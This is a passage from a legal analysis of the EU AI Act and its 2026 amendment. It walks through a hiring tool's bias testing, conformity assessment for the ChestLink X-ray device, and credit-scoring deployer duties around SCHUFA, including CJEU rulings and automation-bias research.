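Article 9 requires the company to test the tool before sale and, as appropriate, throughout development. The tests must show that the tool performs consistently for its intended purpose and complies with Articles 8 to 15. The company must define the metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" beforehand, and they must suit that purpose. Otherwise, the company could look at the results and then choose whichever metric made its tool look best.

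The Act does not say which metrics to use or where to set the thresholds. Suppose, for example, that the company tests its tool on 1,000 past applications, 600 from men and 400 from women, and has it select the best 200. Experienced recruiters have separately judged which applicants were suitable.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Shortlisted by the tool | 144 | 56 |
| Selection rate | 24% | 14% |
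| Judged suitable by recruiters | 180 | 70 |
| Suitable applicants shortlisted | 126 | 49 |
| Share of suitable applicants shortlisted | 70% | 70% |

The selection rate for women divided by the rate for men is 14/24, or 0.58. Under the "four-fifths rule", which US federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. To reach 0.8 with a shortlist of 200, the tool would have to select at least 70 women.

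By another common measure, the tool treats the two groups equally, because it finds 70% of the men and 70% of the women whom the recruiters judged suitable. The selection rates differ almost entirely because the recruiters judged 30% of the men suitable but only 17.5% of the women. The company cannot tell from these figures alone whether that judgement was sound. If it was, the tool reproduces a real difference in this pool of applicants. If it was biased, the tool has copied the bias, and the equal 70% figures conceal it.

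The company also has to choose a sample size. With 1,000 applications, the gap of 10 percentage points has a margin of error of about 5 points at the 95% confidence level. With 100 applications, the margin would be about 15 points, and the company could not distinguish the same gap from chance. A threshold that ignored this uncertainty would give companies an incentive to run small tests, which is a good reason to express thresholds in terms of probability.

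One company could therefore require a ratio of 0.8 and reject this tool, while another could require equal treatment of suitable applicants and approve it. Both would have set a metric and a threshold in advance. The second company would still have to defend its choice as appropriate, and Article 10 separately requires it to look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take measures against them. EU equality law does not set a numerical threshold either. It prohibits a neutral-looking practice that puts one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. A market surveillance authority or a court would have to decide case by case.

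A fixed pass mark for fairness would be simpler to enforce, but it would fit badly with a law that covers exam scoring, border control and credit as well as hiring. It might also encourage companies to adjust their rankings until they just passed. Without one, however, an employer comparing two compliant tools cannot assume that they met the same standard.

### Testing for bias with sensitive data

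To compare selection rates, the company must know which group each applicant belongs to. This is fairly easy for sex and age, which are not among the special categories of data that the GDPR protects most strictly. Those categories include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. To check whether its tool disadvantages disabled people, for example, the company would need health data, which the GDPR generally prohibits it from processing without a specific legal ground.

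Article 4a, which the 2026 amendment introduced, provides such a ground. It replaces Article 10(5) and keeps its conditions for providers of high-risk systems. They may use special categories of data to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary. The company must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must restrict access, apply state-of-the-art security measures such as pseudonymisation, and not pass the data to anyone else. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Its records must explain why it needed the data.

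The amendment also lets deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, use such data under the same safeguards. According to Recital 9 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), this is because bias can arise from how an organisation uses a system, and in systems that are not high-risk. The same recital says the legal ground applies early so that providers can prepare for the high-risk rules. The company can therefore test for ethnic bias while still developing the tool.

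Article 4a permits the company to use sensitive data, but the company still has to obtain it, and few CVs mention ethnic origin or disability. The company could ask volunteers, who may differ from ordinary applicants, or guess ethnic origin from names, which produces errors. It will often start with synthetic applications, because Article 4a requires the company to consider them first. The company gives the tool copies of the same CV that differ only in a name or another sign of group membership. Any systematic difference in the scores must then come from that sign.

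Researchers have used this method on the general-purpose models that hiring tools build on. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang, Lin and Tai (2025) had five models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 CVs for entry-level jobs. They assigned the candidates' apparent sex and race at random. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, and gave Black men lower scores. At a given cut-off, these differences could change a candidate's chance of being hired by roughly 1 to 3 percentage points.

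*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found a different pattern. The researchers had models decide whom to interview and added realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between groups, favouring Black over white candidates and women over men. Simple instructions not to discriminate had worked in stripped-down tests but failed once the researchers added these details.

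Both studies tested general models, not finished commercial tools, and newer models have since replaced those they used. They also found bias in opposite directions for Black men, which suggests that the direction of bias depends heavily on the task and the prompt. The company therefore has to test its own tool, with its own instructions and the kind of job descriptions its customers write, rather than rely on a published audit of the underlying model.

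### Trials under real-world conditions

The sensitivity to context is also a reason to try the tool with real employers before selling it. Article 60 allows this for systems on the Annex III list, and the trial does not count as placing the tool on the market. The company must register the trial, send a testing plan to the market surveillance authority of the country concerned, and obtain its approval. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the company may treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules out tacit approval. The trial may last up to six months, and the company can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority and explains why.

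Applicants must give informed consent and can withdraw at any time without disadvantage. The company must also be able to reverse or disregard the tool's predictions and recommendations. These conditions are hard to meet in recruitment because an applicant who wants the job may not feel free to refuse, and a rejection is difficult to reverse once someone else has started work.

The safest design is to run the tool in parallel. Recruiters select candidates as usual without seeing the rankings, and the company compares their choices with the rankings afterwards. The trial then cannot harm anyone's chances, and people who refuse to take part lose nothing. But because recruiters never see the scores, the company learns little about automation bias. To study that, it would have to let the rankings influence real decisions or use invented vacancies.

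Testing the tool on old applications is simpler because it involves no live recruitment and needs no approval under Article 60. But data protection law still applies, and the test shows only how the tool would have ranked past candidates.

### From quality management to the CE marking

Article 17 requires the company to have a quality management system, meaning written policies and procedures. These must cover, among other things, the design and testing of its tools, data management, risk management, record-keeping, contact with authorities and the reporting of serious incidents. The company must also set out which managers and staff are responsible for each part. The effort should be proportionate to the company's size, but a start-up must provide the same level of protection as a large firm.

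The company then carries out the conformity assessment itself, using the internal procedure in Annex VI, as Article 43 requires. It checks that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It examines the technical documentation to assess whether the tool meets Articles 8 to 15, and verifies that the development process and the plan for monitoring the tool match that documentation. No outside organisation sees the results unless an authority asks for them.

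If the tool passes, the company signs an EU declaration of conformity and takes legal responsibility for the tool's compliance. It adds the CE marking, which for software can be digital if users can easily find it in the interface. It also registers itself and the tool in the EU database, most of which is open to the public. A rejected applicant who knows the tool's name could look it up there and see that the company has declared it compliant, but could not see the test results behind the declaration.

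After the first sale, Article 72 requires the company to monitor the tool for as long as it is in use. The company has to actively collect and analyse data on the tool's performance. The most useful data would be each employer's selection rates for different groups. Employers hold those data, so the company would be wise to secure access in its contracts. The 2024 text provided for a binding template for the monitoring plan, but the 2026 amendment replaced the template with guidance. If the data show that the tool no longer complies, the company must take corrective action. It also has separate duties to report serious incidents.

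A substantial modification requires a new assessment. If the company replaces the underlying language model with a newer one, it probably has to repeat the tests and sign a new declaration, unless it planned the change in the first assessment. Planning such changes in advance could save a lot of work for a company that updates its model several times a year.

### The state of the harmonised standards

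The August 2025 deadline that CEN and CENELEC missed was already an extension. The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023 and originally wanted them by April 2025, according to *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (European Parliament's research service, 2026).

The first standard, EN 18286, covers quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it gained legal effect on 14 October, when the Official Journal published its reference, according to the tracker Digital Policy Alert. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control throughout a system's life cycle, which organisations in any sector can use to show that they comply with Article 17. All the other standards were still in development in October, according to the European Parliament's research service.

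EN 18286 helps the company organise its work, including its testing, but following it does not create a presumption that the ranking tool itself is accurate, robust or free of unlawful bias. CEN-CENELEC's claim that the standard "changes everything" is therefore an exaggeration for this tool. It is also uncertain how far the presumption of conformity extends to quality management, since the European Commission's request to the standards bodies describes it as covering Articles 9 to 15. Without the missing standards, the company can still assess its tool using other methods and document them, but it is less certain that an authority will accept the result.

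A separate concern is that organisations outside the legislature write the standards, and their choices can determine how companies measure discrimination in practice, although the Commission reviews each finished standard before citing it. On 27 November 2026, the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Even a complete set of standards might not include a fairness threshold, because Article 9 ties thresholds to the purpose of each system.

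### The dispute over self-assessment

The company chooses the metrics for its tool, sets the thresholds, judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable and signs the declaration. It has a financial interest in a favourable result. The EDPB and the EDPS asked for outside assessment before sale to be the general rule for high-risk systems, in their 2021 joint opinion on the Commission's original proposal. The legislators did not adopt this for most of the uses listed in Annex III.

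In the explanatory memorandum to that proposal, the Commission defended self-assessment by arguing that the field was very innovative, that expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to accumulate, and that internal checks could work if authorities enforced the rules strongly afterwards. Self-assessment also avoids a queue at a small number of notified bodies, which would hurt start-ups most. A provider that makes a false declaration takes a risk, because an authority can demand the test reports and order a recall.

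The argument about expertise was stronger in 2021 than it is now. Researchers have since published many audits of language models in hiring, and the basic method of comparing otherwise identical CVs is not difficult. The legislators anticipated such a change, and Article 43 allows the Commission to extend outside assessment to the rest of Annex III without a new law.

Outside assessment would solve only part of the problem, however. A notified body would also have to decide whether a selection ratio of 0.58 was acceptable, with no more guidance from the Act than the company has. The company would pay for the assessment, so the conflict of interest would be weaker but would not disappear. An outsider would be most useful for checking that the company had set its thresholds before it saw the results and had not left out unfavourable tests.

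The case for self-assessment therefore depends mainly on enforcement after sale, where the objection is stronger. Many member states were late in setting up their authorities, and discrimination by a ranking tool is hard to notice from outside because each applicant sees only their own rejection. Unless authorities ask for test reports without waiting for complaints, a company with a weak assessment may well never have to defend it.

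## High-risk by product: an AI diagnostic device

ChestLink, a program from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, reads chest X-rays. When it finds with high confidence that an image shows nothing abnormal, it writes the final report without a radiologist. A radiologist reports on all the others. Oxipit obtained the CE marking for ChestLink in 2022 as a class IIb medical device, the second-highest of four risk classes in the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR). The AI Act treats AI in products that already need an outside safety check as high-risk, even when its use, such as reading X-rays, is not one of the sensitive uses in Annex III.

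### The two-part test

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. First, it must be a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. Second, that law must require an outside body to assess the product before sale.

ChestLink meets the first condition because diagnostic software is itself a medical device. It meets the second because the MDR puts software that informs diagnoses in class IIa or higher, and manufacturers can certify most class I devices themselves but none in higher classes. As OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026) explains, most AI devices that need a notified body are therefore high-risk, but the AI Act does not change their class under the MDR. High-risk status depends on the MDR class, so if legislators moved some diagnostic software down to class I, it would no longer be high-risk under Article 6(1),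 even with no change to the AI Act.

Annex I has two sections, and which one covers a product matters more to its manufacturer than the high-risk label. Section A lists eleven laws on products such as toys, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices. AI in these products must meet the requirements of both the AI Act and the product law. Section B covers cars, aircraft, trains and, since July 2026, machinery. AI in those products can also be high-risk, but almost none of the Act's duties apply to it directly. Manufacturers must meet the Act's requirements only once the EU has written them into the law on the product.

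### What counts as a safety component

The definition of "safety component" matters for AI built into a larger product, such as the X-ray machine that takes ChestLink's images. Under Article 3(14), a component qualifies if it fulfils a safety function or if its failure endangers people's health and safety or property. The 2026 amendment added that a component fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate such risks. A new Article 6(1a) excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control.

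An AI program that cuts off the X-ray beam when the dose gets too high for the patient's size is a safety component, because it is meant to prevent harm. A program that rearranges the machine's menus to suit each operator only adds convenience, so it is not a safety component. But if a malfunction in the menu program could hide a dose warning, Article 6(1b) would make it one.

That last rule means the amendment narrowed the definition less than the new exclusions suggest. Recital 7 of the amendment emphasizes the purpose the provider has determined, but the test based on failure was already in the 2024 text. A provider cannot avoid that test by describing the product differently. Manufacturers also cannot use a narrower definition from their own sector. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines treat Article 3(14) as the only relevant definition.

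Article 6(1c) makes a smaller change. If a product needs an outside assessment only because of risks such as radio interference, that assessment no longer makes the AI inside it high-risk.

### One assessment under two laws

The rules for products start on 2 August 2028 and will exempt the version of ChestLink already on sale. Suppose, then, that Oxipit launches a redesigned version in 2029.

Under Article 43(3), Oxipit would follow the MDR procedure, and the notified body would check compliance with Articles 8 to 15 as part of it. Oxipit would keep a single technical file. The MDR part would include the clinical evaluation, the evidence that the device works on patients, and the AI Act part would add details such as where the training images came from and which patients they represent. Article 17(3) also allows Oxipit to build the AI procedures into its MDR quality system, and Article 9(10)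 does the same for risk management. The European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), a joint FAQ from the EU's medical device and AI coordination bodies, covers how the two laws fit together. According to OpenRegulatory, manufacturers may combine the paperwork but must still meet both sets of requirements in full.

The notified body audits the company and examines the file. Under Annex VII of the AI Act, it can inspect the training and test data, demand further tests or run its own. As a last resort, it can examine the trained model, including its parameters. If the training data don't meet the Act's requirements, Oxipit has to retrain the system before it can apply again. The 2026 amendment made the Act's quality management rules, with their periodic audits, an explicit part of this procedure. If ChestLink passes, Oxipit signs one declaration of conformity for both laws and affixes one CE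 marking.

Human oversight would probably be the hardest requirement for ChestLink to meet, since its selling point is that no radiologist sees the images it reports as normal. Article 14 does not require a person to check every output, so Oxipit could propose that radiologists review a random sample of them and switch the program off if they find too many missed abnormalities. The notified body would have to judge whether the sample was large enough and the number of errors acceptable.

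Some other product laws let a manufacturer avoid the notified body by following harmonised standards. The amendment keeps that choice for products containing high-risk AI, but only if the manufacturer also applies standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for the AI. Those standards don't exist yet, so the option is of little use for now. The MDR offers no such choice for a device like ChestLink.

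### Changes planned in advance

Software that keeps learning may differ after a year from the version the notified body assessed. A substantial modification normally requires a new assessment, but Article 43(4) exempts changes to a learning system if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical file at the first assessment. The file must also explain how the system will continue to comply as it changes.

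Under such a plan, Oxipit might retrain ChestLink's model every six months on new images from hospitals that use the same types of X-ray machine. It would set the test in advance, using 10,000 images that are never used for training, 2,000 of which show an abnormality. The new version could replace the old one only if it wrongly cleared no more than 10 of those 2,000 (0.5%) and did no worse for women, older patients or any single type of machine. The notified body would approve the plan once, and updates that stayed within it would not need a new assessment under the AI Act.

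An update to read CT scans or children's X-rays would fall outside this plan and change the intended purpose, so it would need a new assessment. The plan does not cover a new model architecture either, but under Article 3(23) an unplanned change that does not change the intended purpose is a substantial modification only if it affects compliance. Oxipit would have to test the new model to find out whether it does.

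The plan does not determine whether a change needs the notified body's approval under the MDR, which has its own rules. An update could therefore need approval under one law but not the other. This is one of the better arguments that the two laws overlap badly, since a single technical file does not solve the problem.

### Which notified bodies may assess AI

About 50 notified bodies are designated under the MDR. The AI Act requires a separate designation, for which no comparable figure is widely cited. That designation depends on national authorities, and Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reported that some member states were late in appointing those authorities.

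A designation covers only the types of AI for which the body has shown competence, and the amendment introduced a list of codes to identify them. To assess ChestLink, a body would need AIP 0111, for AI under the MDR, and AIH 0204, for machine learning on images and video. If Oxipit used a language model to write the reports, the body would probably also need AIH 0301, for generative AI.

To prevent a bottleneck, Article 43(3) lets bodies already notified under a Section A law assess AI without being designated under the AI Act, though they must apply for that designation by 28 January 2028. They must have shown, as part of their existing notification, that they are independent of the manufacturers and have enough competent staff, including people who know the relevant types of AI.

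The binding article in the European Union's amendment sets a deadline for bodies to apply but no end date for the interim power. Recital 18 instead describes the power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026. It would then expire about six months before the high-risk rules for products begin, and would help only manufacturers that sought an assessment early. The article's wording makes more sense, because a body that applied in January 2028 might still be waiting for a decision in August. A manufacturer planning a launch that summer would still be safer with a body that already had its designation.

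### The dispute over double regulation

The device industry wants a single law to govern its products. In *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, the trade association MedTech Europe gives the example of software that detects cancer in tissue samples. Its maker must already demonstrate clinical validity, monitor the product after sale and manage its safety throughout its life. The association argues that a separate procedure for the AI would repeat this work without adding a meaningful check for patients. The cost would fall largely on small firms, which make up around 90% of the industry's more than 38,000 companies, according to the European Commission.

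The AI Act does not require a separate procedure, since Article 43(3) puts both sets of requirements into one assessment. The industry is still right that two sets of rules must be interpreted consistently, by bodies that need two designations. This burden is a reason to coordinate the laws, but it does not by itself justify dropping one of them.

Parliament sided with the industry and voted on 26 March 2026 to move all the Section A laws to Section B. The technology association DIGITALEUROPE (2026) defended the change as embedding the AI requirements in sector law, not as deregulation. But Health Action International, which campaigns on patients' access to medicines, warned in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) that AI devices would keep the "high-risk" label but lose any meaningful high-risk obligations.

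Either description could prove accurate, depending on whether the EU writes equivalent requirements into the MDR. The MDR requires evidence of safety and performance, but it has no detailed counterpart to the AI Act's rules on training data. A device could perform well on average and still miss disease more often in a group under-represented in its training images. A careful notified body might find this problem under the MDR alone, but the AI Act obliges the manufacturer to look for it.

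The Council wanted to keep both laws in force, and its position prevailed in the May 2026 deal, as MedTech Europe acknowledged, so medical devices stayed in Section A. In return, the new Article 2(13) allows the Commission to limit specific duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where a Section A law gives equal or better protection and the overall level of protection does not fall. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify these cases in delegated acts, which are detailed rules that Parliament or the Council can veto. For ChestLink, the Commission could plausibly trim some of the general risk management duties, which the MDR also covers, but a limit on the training data rules would be harder to justify.

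The amendment made an exception for machinery, moving it to Section B but obliging the Commission to add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation. These must be in force by 2 August 2028 and reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and its duties on quality management, logs, monitoring and incident reporting. Until the Machinery Regulation has its own AI standards, manufacturers may rely on those written for the AI Act.

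### Proposals to move medical devices as well

The compromise may not last for medical devices. In December 2025 the Commission had separately proposed a revision of the MDR and the related law on laboratory tests that would move both to Section B. According to *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*, by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, the AI Act's high-risk requirements would then apply to devices only if the Commission adopted a further act applying them. The Commission could decide not to adopt one, whereas it must write the requirements for machinery by a fixed date.

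The German Medical Association (Bundesärztekammer, 2026) objected to this gap in July 2026. It asked legislators either to drop the move or to write the AI Act's requirements, including the duties of hospitals and other users, directly into the MDR. Otherwise, it warned, the old requirements would lapse before new ones took effect.

Industry lobbying continued in October, when MedTech Europe, DIGITALEUROPE and four other organisations asked Parliament and the Council to avoid duplication between the two laws, according to Quotidiano Sanità's *Dispositivi medici con AI. Sei organizzazioni europee chiedono un unico percorso regolatorio* (2026). RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that Parliament's health committee voted on the revision on 3 December 2026 and largely kept the Commission's proposal.

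The TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's testing organisations, responded the same day that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such checks, so it is no more neutral than the manufacturers. Still, its criticism suggests that the move to Section B survived the vote. The full Parliament was due to vote later in December, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

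Parliament still has to agree on a final text with the Council, which defended parallel rules only months earlier. If the move becomes law before August 2028, a redesigned ChestLink might never have to meet the AI Act's requirements directly. Any delegated acts limiting those requirements for medical devices would then be pointless, since Article 2(13) covers only the laws in Section A.

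## Duties of organisations that use high-risk systems: credit scoring by SCHUFA

SCHUFA is a private German credit bureau that gives lenders and other companies a score for how likely a person is to pay. It collects data from more than 10,000 companies, and people in Germany need its report to take out a loan, rent a flat or open a bank account, according to Logan, in *SCHUFA score will be simplified and available online from 2026*. Annex III lists credit scoring as high-risk, so the maker of a scoring system must build and assess it in much the same way as the tool that ranks job applicants. The effect on a borrower also depends on what lenders do with the score, so the Act also places duties on deployers, the organisations that use the system.

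These duties start on 2 December 2027 and might not apply to SCHUFA's current score. The bureau introduced it in 2026, so the exemption for older systems would cover it until it is significantly redesigned. According to the law firm PwC Legal, the score uses a points scale up to 999 instead of percentages, and consumers can recalculate it without statistical training. It may therefore not count as AI, depending on how SCHUFA set the points, because the Act excludes programs that only execute rules written by people. For these reasons, the examples below assume AI systems launched in 2028.

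### Who is the provider and who is the deployer

A bank that buys a score receives a number and never operates the software. SCHUFA develops the system and uses it under its own name, which makes it both provider and deployer. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give nearly the same example, in which a credit agency deploys the system and a "third party" uses the score to decide on a loan. The system is high-risk even though the agency and the third party are different organisations.

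| Situation | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| SCHUFA runs its system and sends a bank the score | SCHUFA | SCHUFA |
| A bank buys scoring software and runs it on its applicants | Software company | Bank |
| A bank builds scoring software for its own use | Bank | Bank |
| A bank substantially modifies software it bought | Bank | Bank |

On this reading, a bank that buys only the score has none of the deployer's duties, even though it sets the cut-off and refuses the loan. But a court could decide that a bank that requests thousands of scores is using the system under its own authority. Many banks will be deployers anyway, because they feed the bureau's score into their own scoring software.

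Under Article 25, a bank that uses another company's credit-scoring software takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own brand on the software or substantially modifies it. In the case of branding, the bank and the software company can agree by contract that the company will carry out the duties. Retraining the model on the bank's own loan defaults could count as a substantial modification. Raising the approval threshold from 600 to 650 points normally would not, if the instructions leave that setting to the customer.

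A bank can also become a provider by changing a system's purpose. Under the draft guidelines, software that sorts customers for personalised marketing is not high-risk as long as the result is not used to assess their creditworthiness. A bank that starts refusing loans based on those marketing categories makes the software high-risk and must put it through the whole procedure. The same could happen with fraud detection software, which Annex III exempts.

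The original maker then stops being the provider of that system but must still help the new provider. Since the 2026 amendment, Article 25(2) has specified that this help includes information on known limitations and failure modes. A bank should check the terms before repurposing a system, because it can't count on this help if the maker has ruled out high-risk uses.

### What Article 26 requires of a bank

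Suppose a bank buys scoring software in 2028 and gives it each applicant's income, debts and SCHUFA score. Article 26, in the amended version published by Osborne Clarke, requires the bank to take technical and organisational measures to follow the maker's instructions. If the instructions warn that the software is unreliable for self-employed people, the bank can't simply run it on them.

The bank must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. A junior employee who needs a manager's signature for every departure from the score would hardly have that authority. The bank must also ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. For example, it can check whether its staff entered an applicant's income correctly, but not the records behind the SCHUFA score.

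The bank must monitor the software while using it and pass relevant findings to the maker. If it has reason to think that the software presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must inform the maker and the market surveillance authority and suspend use. It must also report serious incidents. A bank that complies with the internal governance rules of EU financial law automatically fulfils the monitoring duty. However, those rules exist largely to keep banks financially sound, and wrongly refusing a reliable borrower rarely endangers a bank.

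The bank must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, as part of its financial records. It must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or support decisions about them. Article 26 does not specify when or in what form, so a sentence in the online application might be enough. If the bank buys only the score, the duty to tell applicants would fall on SCHUFA, which may have no direct contact with them.

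Employers must inform workers and their representatives before making those workers "subject to" a high-risk system. Loan officers who only read the scores are probably not subject to it, but they would be if the software also rated them by how often they overrode the scores.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess, before first use, how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights. It covers public bodies and private companies that provide public services, for all Annex III uses except critical infrastructure. It also covers every deployer of systems for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A private bank must therefore carry out an assessment for its scoring software, but a private employer that provides no public services does not need one for a tool that ranks job applicants.

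The article lists six items to include. The sketch below fills them in for an invented bank that expects 40,000 applications a year and recommendations to refuse a quarter of them.

| Required content | Entry for the bank |
|---|---|
| How the deployer will use the system | It scores all online applications for loans up to €50,000. The bank approves high scores automatically, and an officer decides on the rest. |
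| Period and frequency of use | Daily from March 2028, about 40,000 applications a year |
| People likely to be affected | All applicants, especially young adults, recent immigrants and self-employed people |
| Specific risks of harm | Refusing reliable borrowers with short or incorrect records; indirect discrimination through age or address; sudden drops in score after an update |
| Human oversight | An officer spends 15 minutes on each of the 10,000 recommended refusals and may approve the loan. |
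| Measures if a risk materialises | A different officer reviews complaints within 14 days. The bank compares refusal rates between groups every quarter and suspends the software if it cannot explain a gap. |

Writing down the oversight entry shows how much staff time oversight requires. Spending fifteen minutes on each of 10,000 cases takes 2,500 hours a year, or about one and a half full-time posts. If the bank budgets for half a post, each applicant gets less than five minutes.

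The federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv) collected complaints about the changeover to SCHUFA's new score in 2026. Its *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) describes a man with more than €300,000 in liquid funds and no debts who objects to his new score of 695, and others who report an abrupt fall from a better rating under the old system. Complaints can't show how common such cases are, and PwC Legal notes that old and new scores are not directly comparable. Still, the complaints are a good reason for a bank to run a new version alongside the old one before relying on it.

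Much of this overlaps with the data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires for processing likely to pose a high risk to people. The 2024 text said only that the new assessment should "complement" the older one. Under the 2026 amendment, a bank may refer to or copy in the parts of its data protection assessment that already meet a requirement of Article 27. It must still add whatever is missing, which could well be the details of human oversight. In similar cases, it can also reuse an earlier assessment or rely on one by the software's maker.

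The bank must send the results to the market surveillance authority, using a questionnaire that the AI Office has to develop, and update the assessment when circumstances change. It doesn't need the authority's approval, and Article 27 sets no level of risk at which it must abandon its plan. If the bank buys only a score, then under the draft guidelines' interpretation SCHUFA would have to write the assessment, even though it may not know each lender's cut-offs or complaint procedures.

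### Two court rulings on credit scores

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) had already dealt with a similar division of responsibility in data protection law in *OQ v Land Hessen* (C-634/21, 2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection authority in Hesse rejected her complaint, and she challenged the rejection in court in Wiesbaden.

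The dispute concerned Article 22 of the GDPR, which in principle prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they significantly affect someone. On 7 December 2023, the CJEU held that calculating the score is itself such a decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The Wiesbaden court had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank generally would not have the information to give one.

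Such scoring is therefore lawful only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. German courts have begun to apply the ruling. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* reports that in March 2025 the Bamberg Regional Court prohibited SCHUFA from producing and passing on one claimant's score solely by automated means, and awarded €1,000 in damages.

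The second case concerned what a company has to explain. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her creditworthiness as too low. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", according to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). Yet *SAFE White Paper 116*, from a Frankfurt research institute, reports that the score the agency sent her indicated very good credit standing. An Austrian court found in 2019 that the agency had not explained enough, but the city of Vienna refused to enforce the judgment.

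On 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, the CJEU held that the agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, because few people could understand it. A company that invokes trade secrets must show the material to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides. National law may not contain a general rule that excludes access to trade secrets.

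### What Article 86 adds

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to clear and meaningful explanations from a deployer that bases a decision about them on a high-risk system. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

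The main difference between Article 86 of the AI Act and the GDPR's right to an explanation is that Article 86 also covers decisions that are not fully automated. If a loan officer weighs the software's score against an applicant's payslips and savings and then refuses the loan, Article 22 of the GDPR probably does not apply, because a person made a real decision. The GDPR's right to an explanation, which the CJEU interpreted in 2025, depends on Article 22, so it probably does not apply either. Article 86 still applies, because the officer relied partly on the score.

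Article 86 adds little in practice for consumer loans, because it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. The EU's Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 lets borrowers demand an explanation and a human review when a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing. Article 86 matters more for decisions not covered by such a law, for example in recruitment. It doesn't give anyone a right to a new decision.

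Article 86 also fits badly with bought scores because it concerns decisions "taken by the deployer". If SCHUFA is the deployer, the bank takes the decision. A court could follow the 2023 ruling and treat the score itself as the decision, but this would be hard to justify because Article 86 distinguishes between the system's output and the decision based on it. The applicant would do better to rely on the GDPR. *Unfit for purpose* (Arnal, 2025), a study for the think tank CEPS, criticises the two sets of rules on credit scoring as overlapping and at times conflicting.

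### Whether human oversight works

Both laws rely on a person being able to correct a bad recommendation. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues tested this with 27 radiologists, who classified mammograms after seeing a category they believed an AI system had suggested. The researchers gave wrong suggestions for 12 of the 40 images. With correct suggestions, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time. With wrong suggestions, the least experienced were right 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

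Lending has been less studied. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes an experiment in which about 1,400 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany made lending or hiring decisions with advice from an AI system. They followed a discriminatory system as readily as a fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness.

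In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report three experiments in the Netherlands with 2,854 participants, 1,345 of them civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. This is evidence against the idea that people defer more to computers than to human experts, but it doesn't show that people notice when advice is wrong.

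Loan officers may do worse than the radiologists, who could check the suggestion against the image, because officers can't tell from an application whether the applicant will repay. They are better placed to catch factual errors, such as a debt that belongs to someone else. If 1,000 of the invented bank's 10,000 recommended refusals were wrong, and its officers did as well as the radiologists, they would correct between 200 and 460.

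Article 26 requires training and authority for the officers, which would probably help somewhat, since the experienced radiologists made fewer errors. The bank could also have officers record their own view before they see the score, or insert test cases with known errors and count how many the officers catch. The Act doesn't require either, but the bank has a legal reason to measure how often its officers follow the score. If they almost always do, a court could find that the score plays the determining role, and the GDPR's prohibition on automated decisions would apply even though a person signed the decision.

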